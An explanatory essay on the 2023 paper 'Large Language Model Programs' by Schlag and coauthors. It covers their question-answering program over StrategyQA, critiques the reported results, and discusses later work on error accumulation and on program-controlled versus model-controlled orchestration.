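# "Large Language Model Programs" by Imanol Schlag and coauthors (2023)

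## What a large language model program is

A large language model program is an ordinary computer program that calls a language model for individual steps of a task, stores the results and selects the next step. Imanol Schlag and his coauthors presented the idea under this name in *Large Language Model Programs*, posted on arXiv on 9 May 2023. The coauthors were Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, Asli Celikyilmaz, Wen-tau Yih, Jason Weston, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Xian Li. The group worked at Meta AI, IDSIA (an AI research institute in Lugano) and KAUST (a university in Saudi Arabia). The website of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper, but Schlag's own publication list still gives it as a preprint.

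A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. A user supplies a prompt and the model continues it, an exchange known as a call. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the new prompt includes the earlier text. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account in one call, so instructions, examples, documents and results so far must all fit inside it.

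*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a compact notation for several standard ways of getting an answer from such a model. Let Q be a question, A an answer and θ the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Asking the question on its own means drawing an answer from p(A | Q, θ). A few-shot prompt puts a small set D of worked examples before the question, which gives p(A | Q, D, θ) without changing θ. Finetuning trains the model further on D, which changes the parameters to θ′, so the prompt can omit the examples and the answer is drawn from p(A | Q, θ′). A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps T that the model writes out before its answer, so that p(A, T | Q) = p(T | Q) p(A | T, Q). The model usually generates both T and A in a single call, in which case intermediate results exist only in the text of T.

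### The proposal

An LLM program keeps intermediate results in ordinary variables instead of in the model's text. The programmer splits the task into smaller and smaller parts until the model can do each one in a single call. For each part, the code builds a prompt containing only the instructions, examples and data that part needs. It then reads and stores the output and picks the next step. The code therefore holds both the system's state, which is what it must remember between steps, and its control flow, which is the order of steps, including loops, branches and the decision to stop.

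Schlag and colleagues illustrate this with a company website that is too large for the context window. A program that answers questions from such a site could look like this:

```
notes = []
for page in website:
    if LLM("Does this page help answer the question? yes/no", question, page) == "yes":
        notes.append(LLM("List the facts here that bear on the question", question, page))
while length(notes) > limit:
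    notes = [LLM("Merge these into one short note", question, a, b) for a, b in pairs(notes)]
return LLM("Answer the question from these notes", question, notes)
```

For a site of a thousand pages, the first loop makes at least a thousand calls, each containing at most one page. If the number of pages doubles, the loop runs twice as long, but the prompt for each page doesn't grow. The model gets no instructions about looping and doesn't have to count the pages already done. Each call also has a narrow job. The first may return only "yes" or "no", so a developer can test it alone on pages where the right answer is known. In the notation above, every step draws its output from p(output | c, θ), where the code computes a new context c from the stored state and θ stays the same.

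One alternative to a large language model program is to put the whole site and a description of the procedure in one long prompt. The model would have to carry out the search within its output, keeping track of which pages it had covered. Another is to finetune the model on examples of the procedure, which would amount to transcripts of an expert going through websites. Schlag and colleagues object that such data is hard to get and expensive for any complex behaviour. They would rather identify the particular low-level skill a model lacks and collect data for that.

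A model that calls a calculator is less like an LLM program than it looks, because the system is model-controlled, unlike the website program, which is program-controlled. The model writes text until it produces a request for a calculation, surrounding code runs the calculation, and the result goes back into the prompt. The model's output determines when the tool is called and when the process ends, and the state is kept in a transcript that grows with every step. Schlag and colleagues make this criticism of the robot planners of 2022, which passed the entire history to the LLM and had no way to update a memory outside it. On a long enough task, the history would become too long for the model to handle.

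### The limits of 2023 models, and what became of them

The case for the method rested partly on the limits of models at the time. The most concrete was the context window, which the paper puts at a few thousand tokens. That is roughly ten pages, going by Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. Newer models no longer have that limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) takes a million tokens and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* takes 1,050,000, or some 2,500 pages. Many companies could fit their website in one prompt of that length, though OpenAI doubles the input price once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

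A model may not use text well even when it fits in the context window. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, and some dropped sharply beyond that. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers a task similar to the website case. Across 26 models, the median loss of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost none. Each model was run at its best settings for each length, so poor tuning does not explain the loss. Much of it came from invented answers about things not in the documents.

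The position of the evidence matters too. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares Jev, a model restricted to a fixed set of possible outputs, with two general LLMs, and all three did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the input. Jev's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, although the longer examples may also be harder. Task difficulty also matters. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on the easier tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their performance fell steeply as the tasks got harder. None of these four studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the size of the effect in the newest models is unclear. Still, the argument for short, selected contexts, which was first made because context windows were short, applies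 even with longer windows.

Another worry in 2023 was that LLMs failed to learn simple algorithms in a general form. The standard example is parity, the task of determining whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones. A person can do this by flipping a switch at each one, however long the string is. Models that had learned the task on short strings tended to fail on longer ones. Similarly, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found in *Decomposed Prompting* that a version of GPT-3 had trouble picking out the letter at a given position in a word, even after many examples. Today the weakness matters much less in practice, because models write code. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra for coding and computer use, and a model that can run a few lines of Python can find the parity of a string of any length. This supports Schlag and colleagues' point as much as it refutes it, since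 a program still does the exact, repetitive part of the work.

Schlag and coauthors also expected instructions in the same prompt to interfere with each other. If a single prompt contained instructions both to reply "yes" or "no" about each page and to write the customer a full answer, the customer might get a "yes". Separate prompts prevent this because each contains only one of the instructions. Recent evidence of such interference is indirect. An engineering post from Anthropic describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall information as the context fills up, and recommends choosing carefully what goes in, but it concerns the amount of text rather than a clash between instructions. Researchers have not settled on one design. *Imprompt* (2026) introduces a language for writing prompts as programs, and its compiler can turn the same program into one large prompt or a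 series of separate steps in an enforced order.

### What the method costs

A programmer has to understand a procedure before writing it as a program, so Schlag and colleagues recommend LLM programs for tasks where people already know how the processing should go. Searching a website is one such task. Finding out why a company's sales have fallen probably isn't, because the sensible second step depends on the result of the first.

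They concede that the system also loses flexibility. The website program above has no branch for a customer who writes "and the cheaper one?", because it stores no conversation. It would treat those words as a new question and go through every page again. A model with the whole exchange in its context would most likely interpret them correctly, even if nobody had planned for them.

Later work has eased the first of these drawbacks by having a model write the program, so that no person has to spell out the procedure for each task. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), one model, the Planner, writes code that steers other models, the Followers. The code extends several candidate texts a few tokens at a time and scores each extension, and the software shifts computing effort towards the candidates with high scores. If the task requires a certain word at a certain place, the program inserts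 it and multiplies the candidate's score by the probability the Follower gave to that word, so candidates where the word fits badly score lower. The Planner still has to get the procedure right, because the Followers are bound by mistakes in its code just as they would be by a human programmer's.

### Forerunners

Schlag and colleagues name Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) as their inspiration. In that report, a large neural network, M, learns to predict what an agent will observe, and a small one, C, learns to act for reward. M's connections stay fixed while C learns. C can send patterns of activation into M and read the results, which lets it "query, edit or invoke subprograms of M", in Schmidhuber's words. He reasons that a small network with access to M's knowledge has far less to learn than one that starts from nothing, provided that the knowledge is relevant. If it is not,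 C can set its connections to M to zero. An LLM program keeps the large fixed model but replaces C with code written by a person, and the code and the model exchange text instead of activations.

*Augmenting Classic Algorithms with Neural Components for Strong Generalisation* (Schlag and Schmidhuber, 2021) is closer in spirit to LLM programs. It put learned components inside two traditional sorting algorithms so that they could sort images of symbols whose meaning and order the system did not know beforehand. These hybrids handled longer sequences better than generic neural networks did. They already divided the work by leaving perception to the network and the procedure to the algorithm, but their learned components had to be trained for the task, whereas an LLM needs only a prompt.

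By 2022 others had described in general terms how to combine LLM calls. The cascades of Dohan and colleagues are probabilistic programs, in which the random variables are strings produced by a language model. In their experiment, one model played both sides of Twenty Questions: Alice, who knows a secret concept, and Bob, who has to guess it. The code began each of Bob's turns with the words "Is the concept", masked the secret word wherever it appeared in Alice's replies, and abandoned a conversation when Bob produced something other than a question. With 50 conversations per concept, Google's LaMDA model solved 29% of the tasks. The code thus controlled what each call received, which is the central feature of an LLM program. Dohan and colleagues were more interested in statistical inference, which here means working out which hidden steps are most probable given a known result, though in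 practice they only drew samples and rejected bad ones.

Decomposed Prompting, which Schlag and colleagues call concurrent work, appeared in October 2022, seven months before their own preprint. Khot and colleagues use one model, the decomposer, to break up the task. To join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", the decomposer generates a first sub-question (what are the words?) and names the prompt that should handle it. A controller, which is ordinary code, sends the sub-question to that prompt and adds the answer to the decomposer's own prompt. The decomposer then generates a sub-question to get the first letter of each word, another to join the letters, and finally an end marker, at which the controller returns "J R". Like an LLM program, Decomposed Prompting uses separate prompts for the steps. But the model generates the list of steps by following worked examples, and the earlier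 sub-questions and answers accumulate in its context. The model and the code therefore share control, whereas Schlag and colleagues would leave it to the code.

People were already writing such programs before any of these descriptions appeared. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI summarised entire books by having a model summarise sections and then summarise the summaries. *Iterated Decomposition* (January 2023) lists a tutorial on writing such programs, two visual editors for chaining model calls, and the software libraries Dust and LangChain. Schlag and colleagues write that recent work was already following the approach implicitly, and a large part of their paper surveys that work. They mainly contribute a name for the approach and a general account of it, including the reasons for hiding from each model call whatever it does not need. They also present one new program, which answers yes-or-no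 questions from a large set of paragraphs.

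## How the example program answers questions from evidence

Like the website program, the example program in *Large Language Model Programs* answers a question from more text than the model can take in at once. It first selects the paragraphs relevant to the question, then builds a chain of reasoning from them, with a separate model call for each step.

### The model and the questions

The program calls OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta released to researchers in 2022. OPT-175B is a "raw" language model, one not finetuned to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Zhang, Roller and colleagues report in *OPT* (2022) that it responds to an instruction by imitating a dialogue that begins with that instruction, and that it easily gets stuck repeating itself. They trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

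The questions come from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) presented in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* Answering the title question, which is typical of the set, requires comparing Aristotle's dates with the date of the laptop's invention, and the question mentions neither. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and Geva and colleagues removed those that most of their test models could answer. Other workers split each question into steps, about three on average, and searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answer them.

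The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset, gives the example question "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" To answer it, the model needs to know that the sea is at most 2,212 metres deep and that sunlight reaches no deeper than about 1,000 metres. The sunlight figure agrees with *How far does light travel in the ocean?*, a page from NOAA, the US ocean agency. Once both numbers are in the prompt, the model only has to compare them, but they come from different articles. All three annotators found the sea's depth in the article on the Black Sea, and two of them found the reach of sunlight in the article on the photic zone, the layer of water that light penetrates.

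Schlag and colleagues kept only the 918 or so questions whose evidence paragraphs cover every step. To answer the rest, the model would have had to draw the missing facts from its training.

### Selecting the paragraphs

Schlag and colleagues tested the obvious way to select paragraphs, which is to show the model a question and a paragraph and ask whether the paragraph is relevant. Half of the 300 test pairs contained a real evidence paragraph and half contained a paragraph from another question, so guessing would score 50%. OPT-175B scored 53.33% with a few-shot prompt and 56.00% when it also wrote a chain of thought. An InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had finetuned to follow instructions, scored 55.67%. Tk-Instruct, a smaller model trained on a large variety of written tasks, scored highest at 61.60%.

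These are poor results for a task that most people would find trivial. OPT's 53.33% means 160 correct answers out of 300, and random guessing would score at least that high about one time in seven. Even Tk-Instruct would be of little use on a large collection. If its error rate were the same for relevant and irrelevant paragraphs, it would wrongly keep about 38 out of 99 irrelevant ones.

The method that worked ranks paragraphs using the probabilities the model assigns to text, not answers it generates. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the text before it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), as used here, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A token with a probability of one half contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6, so a low NLL means that the model predicted the text well. The program places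 the question after each paragraph in turn and computes the question's NLL. It then keeps the few paragraphs that give the lowest NLL.

Schlag and colleagues tested this ranking with 100 paragraphs per question, one from the question's own evidence and 99 from other questions. The question's own paragraph ranked first in 79% of cases and in the top five in 93%, compared with 1% and 5% expected by chance.

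The ranking works because a relevant paragraph makes the question easier to predict. After a paragraph on the depth of the Black Sea, the words "deepest part of the Black Sea" are much more likely than after a paragraph on shrimp. Bayes' rule makes the connection exact. For a question Q and a paragraph P,

log p(P | Q) = log p(Q | P) + log p(P) − log p(Q).

The last term is the same for every paragraph. If all paragraphs are equally likely before the question is known, log p(P) is also the same, so ranking by p(Q | P) gives the same order as ranking by p(P | Q), which is the goal. The method also suits a raw model like OPT, which was trained to predict the next piece of text.

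The 79% and the 53% are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. The 53% comes from judging one paragraph at a time, while the 79% comes from ranking the true paragraph above the others in a set of 100. The paper reports no test of the NLL method on the 300 pairs, or of the yes-or-no prompt on the sets of 100. Still, the ranking figures imply a result for pairs. If the true paragraph ranks first 79% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time, it must rank above a randomly chosen alternative in at least 92% of comparisons. Guessing between two paragraphs would give 50%, and the ranking does far better on this choice than any of the prompted models did on the yes-or-no test. Choosing the better of two paragraphs is easier than judging one alone, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

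The test also made ranking relatively easy. The 99 wrong paragraphs belonged to other questions, so most were about something else, and simple word matching might have eliminated many. Schlag and colleagues give no figure for keyword search. A real company website, by contrast, would have dozens of pages about similar products. In a much harder setting, Geva and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia by keyword, using the question as the query. The top ten results contained only 17% of the paragraphs their annotators had chosen. Finding one paragraph is also often not enough. If a question needs two, and each has an independent 93% chance of reaching the top five, both reach it only 86% of the time.

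Ranking documents by how well they predict the query is an old idea in information retrieval, called query likelihood. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) traces it to a 1998 proposal by Ponte and Croft, who built a simple word-frequency model of each document and computed the probability that it would generate the query. In 2022, Sachan, Lewis and colleagues did this with a pretrained language model and no finetuning in *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation*. They scored each passage by the average log-likelihood of the question given the passage, and the 2023 program uses the same score with the sign reversed. They added one instruction after the passage, asking for a question based on it. Wen-tau Yih coauthored both the 2022 paper and *Large Language Model Programs*, which does not cite it.

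Sachan and colleagues provide the better evidence that the method works, because they tested it on passages that a keyword search had already selected as promising. Reordering the top 1,000 passages raised the share of questions with an answer somewhere in the top 20 from 68.2% to 79.5%, averaged over four datasets. They also tried the reverse, scoring each passage by its likelihood given the question. This gave worse results than keeping the original order, probably because the score then depends heavily on how predictable the passage is regardless of the question.

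Asking a model a question and reading its probabilities can also give different results outside retrieval. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on grammar and word prediction. For example, one can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote that phrase and ask the model which word comes next. Reading the probabilities directly generally gave equal or better results. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found no good evidence that the models' answers to such questions reflect their own probabilities.

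The near-chance results above apply to the models of 2022, and asking can work with newer ones. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) finds that poor explicit judgments come mainly from smaller models and that those of more capable models are informative. In retrieval, *LLM4Ranking* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, which has less than a twentieth of OPT's parameters, scored 0.65 on a standard test when it judged documents for relevance one at a time, compared with 0.51 for keyword search.

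Reading probabilities also has a practical drawback, because the program needs access to them. OPT's weights were available to researchers, but many commercial models return only text. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its own likelihood-based method. A developer who uses a closed model may have to ask the model directly instead.

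### Building the reasoning

After selecting the paragraphs, the program builds a chain of reasoning one step at a time. Each call to OPT contains the question, the steps so far and one paragraph. Because OPT always writes its most likely continuation, only a different paragraph can produce a different next step. The possible chains therefore form a tree with the question at its root and a branch for each choice of paragraph.

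Ten paragraphs and four steps would give 10,000 possible chains, too many to generate for every question. The program instead scores the unfinished chains and extends only the best one, trying every paragraph for its next step. In simplified form, the whole procedure is:

```
P = the 10 paragraphs with the lowest NLL(question | paragraph)
unfinished = [question]
finished = []
while length(finished) <= 3:
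    chain = take the best-scoring chain out of unfinished
    for paragraph in P:
        longer = chain + LLM("next step", chain, paragraph)
        if longer gives an answer: add it to finished
        else: add it to unfinished
return finished
```

Schlag and colleagues call this a variation of beam search. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates and discards the rest, but their pseudocode keeps every unfinished chain and can return to one it passed over earlier. Their text and pseudocode also differ on when to stop. According to the text, the search ends when it produces an answer or reaches a maximum number of steps, at which point the program compares the NLL of a fixed "yes" answer with that of a fixed "no". The pseudocode has no maximum and instead collects at least four finished chains and returns them all, without a rule for choosing between them if they disagree.

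One example in "Large Language Model Programs" is the question "Could the members of The Police perform lawful arrests?" The top ten paragraphs contain everything the program needs. In the first step, the best-scoring paragraph is about the band's members, and OPT lists them: Sting, Stewart Copeland, Andy Summers and Henry Padovani. In the second, OPT uses a more general paragraph about the band and generates the statement that the members are not police officers. In the third, it uses a paragraph explaining that only police officers may arrest people, and generates the conclusion that the band could not perform lawful arrests. The fourth step gives the answer, "no", and the program stops extending that chain.

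The dataset's answer is "no", but the law is less clear than the chain makes it seem. In the copy of StrategyQA on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the evidence for this question includes a paragraph stating that in England and Wales any person may arrest someone they reasonably suspect of an indictable offence. A chain that used this paragraph might well have ended in "yes", which would have counted as wrong, so the choice of paragraph can decide the answer.

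The program's answers depend heavily on how it scores the chains. The simplest score is the average NLL of the steps, each computed with its own paragraph in the context, so that the program extends the most predictable chain. Schlag and colleagues found that this worked reasonably well but favored copying. A step that repeats a phrase from its paragraph is very easy to predict, so it gets an excellent score whether or not it helps. As a result, chains became repetitive or included material irrelevant to the question.

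Their second score measures how much the paragraph and the question each contribute to a step. For a step S, a question Q and a paragraph P:

nll(S | Q, P) = −log p(S | Q, P) / length(S)

ΔP = nll(S | Q, P) − nll(S | Q)

ΔQ = nll(S | Q, P) − nll(S | P)

ΔP is negative if adding the paragraph makes the step easier to predict, which suggests the step draws on the paragraph and not on the model's memory. ΔQ is negative if adding the question makes the step easier to predict, which suggests the step is on topic. The program prioritizes the steps with the lowest ΔP + ΔQ. The formulas apply to single steps, and the paper does not explain how to combine the step scores into a score for a chain.

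An invented example shows what the second score does. Suppose the program has three candidate steps for the Black Sea question. The first gives the depth of the sea, taken from a relevant paragraph. The second is a generic remark, such as "Let us consider the facts." The third is a sentence about winter clothing, copied from an irrelevant paragraph that was selected by mistake.

| Invented step | NLL given Q and P | NLL given Q only | NLL given P only | ΔP | ΔQ | ΔP + ΔQ |
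|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Generic | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Copied, off topic | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 | −2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |

The plain NLL score ranks the useful step last, at 1.2 against 0.3 for each of the other two. The second score ranks it well ahead of the generic remark, which is easy to predict with or without the paragraph, but ranks the copied sentence first. That sentence is almost impossible to predict without its paragraph, so its ΔP is very low, and its ΔQ of zero does not offset this. The sum therefore handles generic steps but can still reward the copying it was meant to discourage. Ranking steps by the worse of their two values would put these three in the right order (−0.3, −0.05 and 0), but whether that would help on real questions is untested.

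### What the program achieved

Schlag and colleagues measured the second part of the program on the fully supported StrategyQA questions. All six results are for OPT-175B with few-shot prompts:

| Method | Information supplied with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | 50.33% |
| Chain of thought | None | 60.11% |
| Tree search, NLL score | One paragraph per step | 65.98% |
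| Tree search, ΔP + ΔQ score | One paragraph per step | 66.41% |
| Direct answer | Golden facts | 81.27% |
| Chain of thought | Golden facts | 81.12% |

The golden facts are statements that StrategyQA provides with each question and that are meant to be sufficient to answer it. For the Black Sea question, they are the two depths.

The better tree search beats the chain of thought by 6.30 percentage points (the abstract gives 6.4%), which closes about 30% of the gap between the chain of thought and the golden facts. The program was still wrong on a third of the questions. For comparison, always giving the more common answer would score 53.9% on StrategyQA's own test set. Two months later, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* that a newer model scored 87% with a plain chain of thought and no program,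 on a different sample of StrategyQA questions.

The paper gives no margins of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate them for results of this kind. If the 918 questions are a random sample and the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the improvement over the chain of thought runs from roughly 2 to 11 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The two tree searches differ by only 0.43 points, or about four questions, which is far too few to show that the more elaborate score is better. The paper also mentions no separate set of questions for choosing between the scores, so the higher figure may be partly due to picking the better one after seeing the results.

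A more serious problem is that the comparison changes two things at once. The tree search was given evidence, while the chain-of-thought baseline had to rely on what OPT had learned in training, so some or all of the 6.30 points could come from the evidence rather than the search. The paper doesn't include the natural control, which is to put the selected paragraphs into one prompt and ask for a chain of thought. Schlag and colleagues argue that even a handful of paragraphs would overflow OPT's context window of 2,048 tokens, but the average StrategyQA question has only 2.33 evidence paragraphs, and two or three would often fit.

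An earlier result suggests that the control might have done well. Geva and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model, to answer StrategyQA questions, and it scored 63.6% without any evidence. It scored 70.7% when given the annotators' paragraphs in a single input of at most 512 tokens. That gain of 7.1 points, made without any search, is slightly larger than the gain from the tree search. The model, the training and the test questions were all different, so this doesn't show how well OPT would have done, but it makes the lack of this baseline a notable gap.

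The golden facts raise a similar difficulty. Schlag and colleagues treat the 81% as an upper bound for OPT. A chain of thought doesn't improve that score, which supports their view that OPT mostly lacked knowledge. But golden facts are much easier to use than paragraphs, because a person has already picked out the relevant points. For the question about The Police, the facts are that the members were musicians, not law enforcement officers, and that only law enforcement officers can perform lawful arrests. The facts also contain errors, and the Allen Institute for AI itself labels them "noisy". One puts the average cost of a Boeing 737 at 1.6 million dollars, but an evidence paragraph for the same question values a 1965 order for 21 of them at 67 million, or about 3.2 million each. So the 81% is a useful reference point, but not a strict limit on what OPT could do with correct information.

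Schlag and colleagues tested the selection and the tree search separately, so there is no accuracy figure for the complete program. When testing the tree search, they assumed that the evidence paragraphs contained everything necessary. In actual use, the search would receive the paragraphs chosen by the selection, which would include irrelevant ones and sometimes lack an essential one. The complete program's accuracy would probably be below 66%, but how far below is unknown.

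### The number of model calls

The program also makes far more model calls than its baseline, a chain of thought, which takes one. Selecting from 100 paragraphs takes 100 calls, one for each NLL. If the search then uses ten paragraphs, each extension of a chain takes ten calls to write the new steps and 20 to score them, because ΔP + ΔQ needs two more NLLs per step, one without the paragraph and one without the question. A chain of four steps, like the one about The Police, needs at least four extensions, or 120 calls. The total is at least 220, and it rises by 30 each time the search goes back to try another chain.

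Compute and running time rise less than 220-fold, because 180 of those calls only score a short text without generating any, and the program can run many of them at the same time. But the same compute could also generate dozens of separate chains of thought for each question, with a majority vote on the answer, and the paper does not compare the program with this method either.

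## Whether program control makes results more reliable

*Large Language Model Programs* makes three claims about reliability: developers can test each step separately, each call to the model contains only the information its step needs, and loops written in code extend to longer inputs because of how they are built.

The work on paragraph selection supports the claim about testing. Schlag and colleagues measured that step separately and found that asking OPT about relevance was barely better than guessing, so they replaced the prompt with a ranking. Final answers alone would not have shown them which step was failing. But separate tests use clean inputs, while in real use each step receives the previous step's mistakes, and they never tested the complete program.

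Such tests also go out of date when the model changes. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, cites a measurement in which GPT-4's score on the same task fell from 84% with the March 2023 version to 51% with the June version. Tests of ordinary code cost almost nothing to run, but developers pay for model calls each time they rerun these tests, and Dingler suspects that this is why so many teams skip them.

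The long-context studies described earlier support keeping each prompt short. The price is that a step cannot use anything the programmer wrongly left out.

The claim about loops is correct but narrow. A loop will score every paragraph in a list, whether there are a hundred or a hundred thousand, but it can't ensure that the right one still ranks first as the list grows. Each added paragraph could outscore the right one, and none can improve its rank.

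When the right paragraph was ranked against 99 wrong ones, it came first 79% of the time. If every wrong paragraph had the same small, independent chance of outranking it, it would come first only about 9% of the time against 999. The real drop would probably be smaller, because the failures seem to cluster in a minority of hard questions. The right paragraph fell outside the top five 7% of the time, which would almost never happen if the chances were equal.

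### How errors accumulate

Suppose a program makes 100 calls, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Not every task is so unforgiving. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, which cites Schlag and colleagues' paper, offer a general way to work out how errors in single calls affect the whole. They represent an algorithm as a graph in which each node is either a model call or ordinary code. If a node takes inputs x₁ to xₖ and produces y, its error is bounded by some function of the errors in its inputs:

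E(y) ≤ f(E(x₁), …, E(xₖ))

The function f depends on the task. To count the digits in a long string, a program can split the string into pieces, have the model count the digits in each piece, and add up the counts in code. The total is off by at most the sum of the errors, and by less if some counts are too high and others too low. If the model sorts pieces of a list and code merges them, the largest error at any position in the merged list is no larger than the largest error in the worst piece. If the model writes several versions of a program and a reliable test picks one that works, only the best version matters, so extra calls make success more likely.

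Splitting an input into smaller pieces often makes results more accurate. When Chen and colleagues had Llama-3-8B count the digits in strings of 200 characters, the totals became more accurate as the pieces got shorter, though the token count rose. They warn that in other tasks a finer split can increase the error. In the website program from the first section, the first step should lean towards keeping pages, because later calls may ignore the note from a wrongly kept page but can't recover a wrongly rejected one.

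When one mistake would ruin the final result, a program can repeat each call and take a majority vote. If each call is 99% accurate and errors are independent, at least two of three votes will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. All 100 steps then succeed about 97% of the time, with three times as many calls.

That figure assumes the three votes fail independently, but they come from the same model and prompt. If the model consistently misreads a certain kind of input, all three votes will be wrong. If half of the errors are of this kind, the chance of a perfect run is only about 60%. If all of them are, it is back to 37%, no matter how many votes the program collects.

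### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models that had to produce the whole list of moves themselves did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

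Meyerson and colleagues gave every move its own call. Each prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and code passed these to the next call. For each move, the program kept sampling answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the correct move wins with probability

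1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

and the whole puzzle succeeds with that probability raised to the number of moves. With one error per 1,000 answers, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

The calculation also explains why each call makes only one move. Votes agree only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. The expected cost therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

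The program also discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced shared errors. Without the discarding rule, the first two votes were both wrong on many more of the million moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

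OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini made every move correctly when the winning answer needed a three-vote lead. Nearly all moves took only the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds. The researchers found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

The result is strong evidence for small steps with error correction, but the conditions were favorable. Every prompt contained the winning strategy, so the model never had to find one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle and say they wanted to test carrying out a plan separately from the insight needed to make one. Every move also had a single correct answer, which made votes easy to compare. Two good summaries of a web page would almost never match word for word, so a program would need another way to decide whether they agree, perhaps another model call, which could also make errors.

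### Program control and model control compared

Unlike the million-step study, *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compared program control with model control. COBOL is an old programming language still common in banks and government offices. Lwin and Kumar had three models translate programs from a standard COBOL test suite, averaging about 1,200 lines, into Python. Both conditions used the same prompts, tools and source programs. Under program control, code applied, validated and tested each translation in a fixed order. Under model control, the model chose the tools, the order, the repairs and when to stop.

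| Model | Control | Mean share of tests passed | Runs passing all tests | 5th percentile of runs | Mean of worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Program | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Program | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
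| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Program | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

Program control had a slightly higher mean and better worst cases for every model, although model control more often produced a translation that passed every test. Model control's mean was lower because its unsuccessful runs failed more tests. The averages imply that an unsuccessful run failed roughly 44% to 57% of its tests under model control, compared with 30% to 35% under program control.

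Which of these is more reliable depends on whether anyone will check the translations. If a programmer has to inspect every translation that fails a test, the number of perfect translations probably matters most, and model control does better. Large failures may matter more if nobody will check.

Model control and program control differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy. Model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens, and for programs that read and write sequential files it cost over $140 per successful translation, compared with about $40 under program control. Mean accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point, and Lwin and Kumar give no margins of error. The test passes they list for each group of programs under program control add up to 9,084, but they give the total as 9,006.

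Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, make a stronger version of the 2023 paper's argument and apply it to agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. They argue that when a model controls a loop, it samples every decision about what to do next from a probability distribution. A model asked to summarize eight web pages may fetch the first one twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A better model will make these mistakes less often, but only a loop written in code rules them out.

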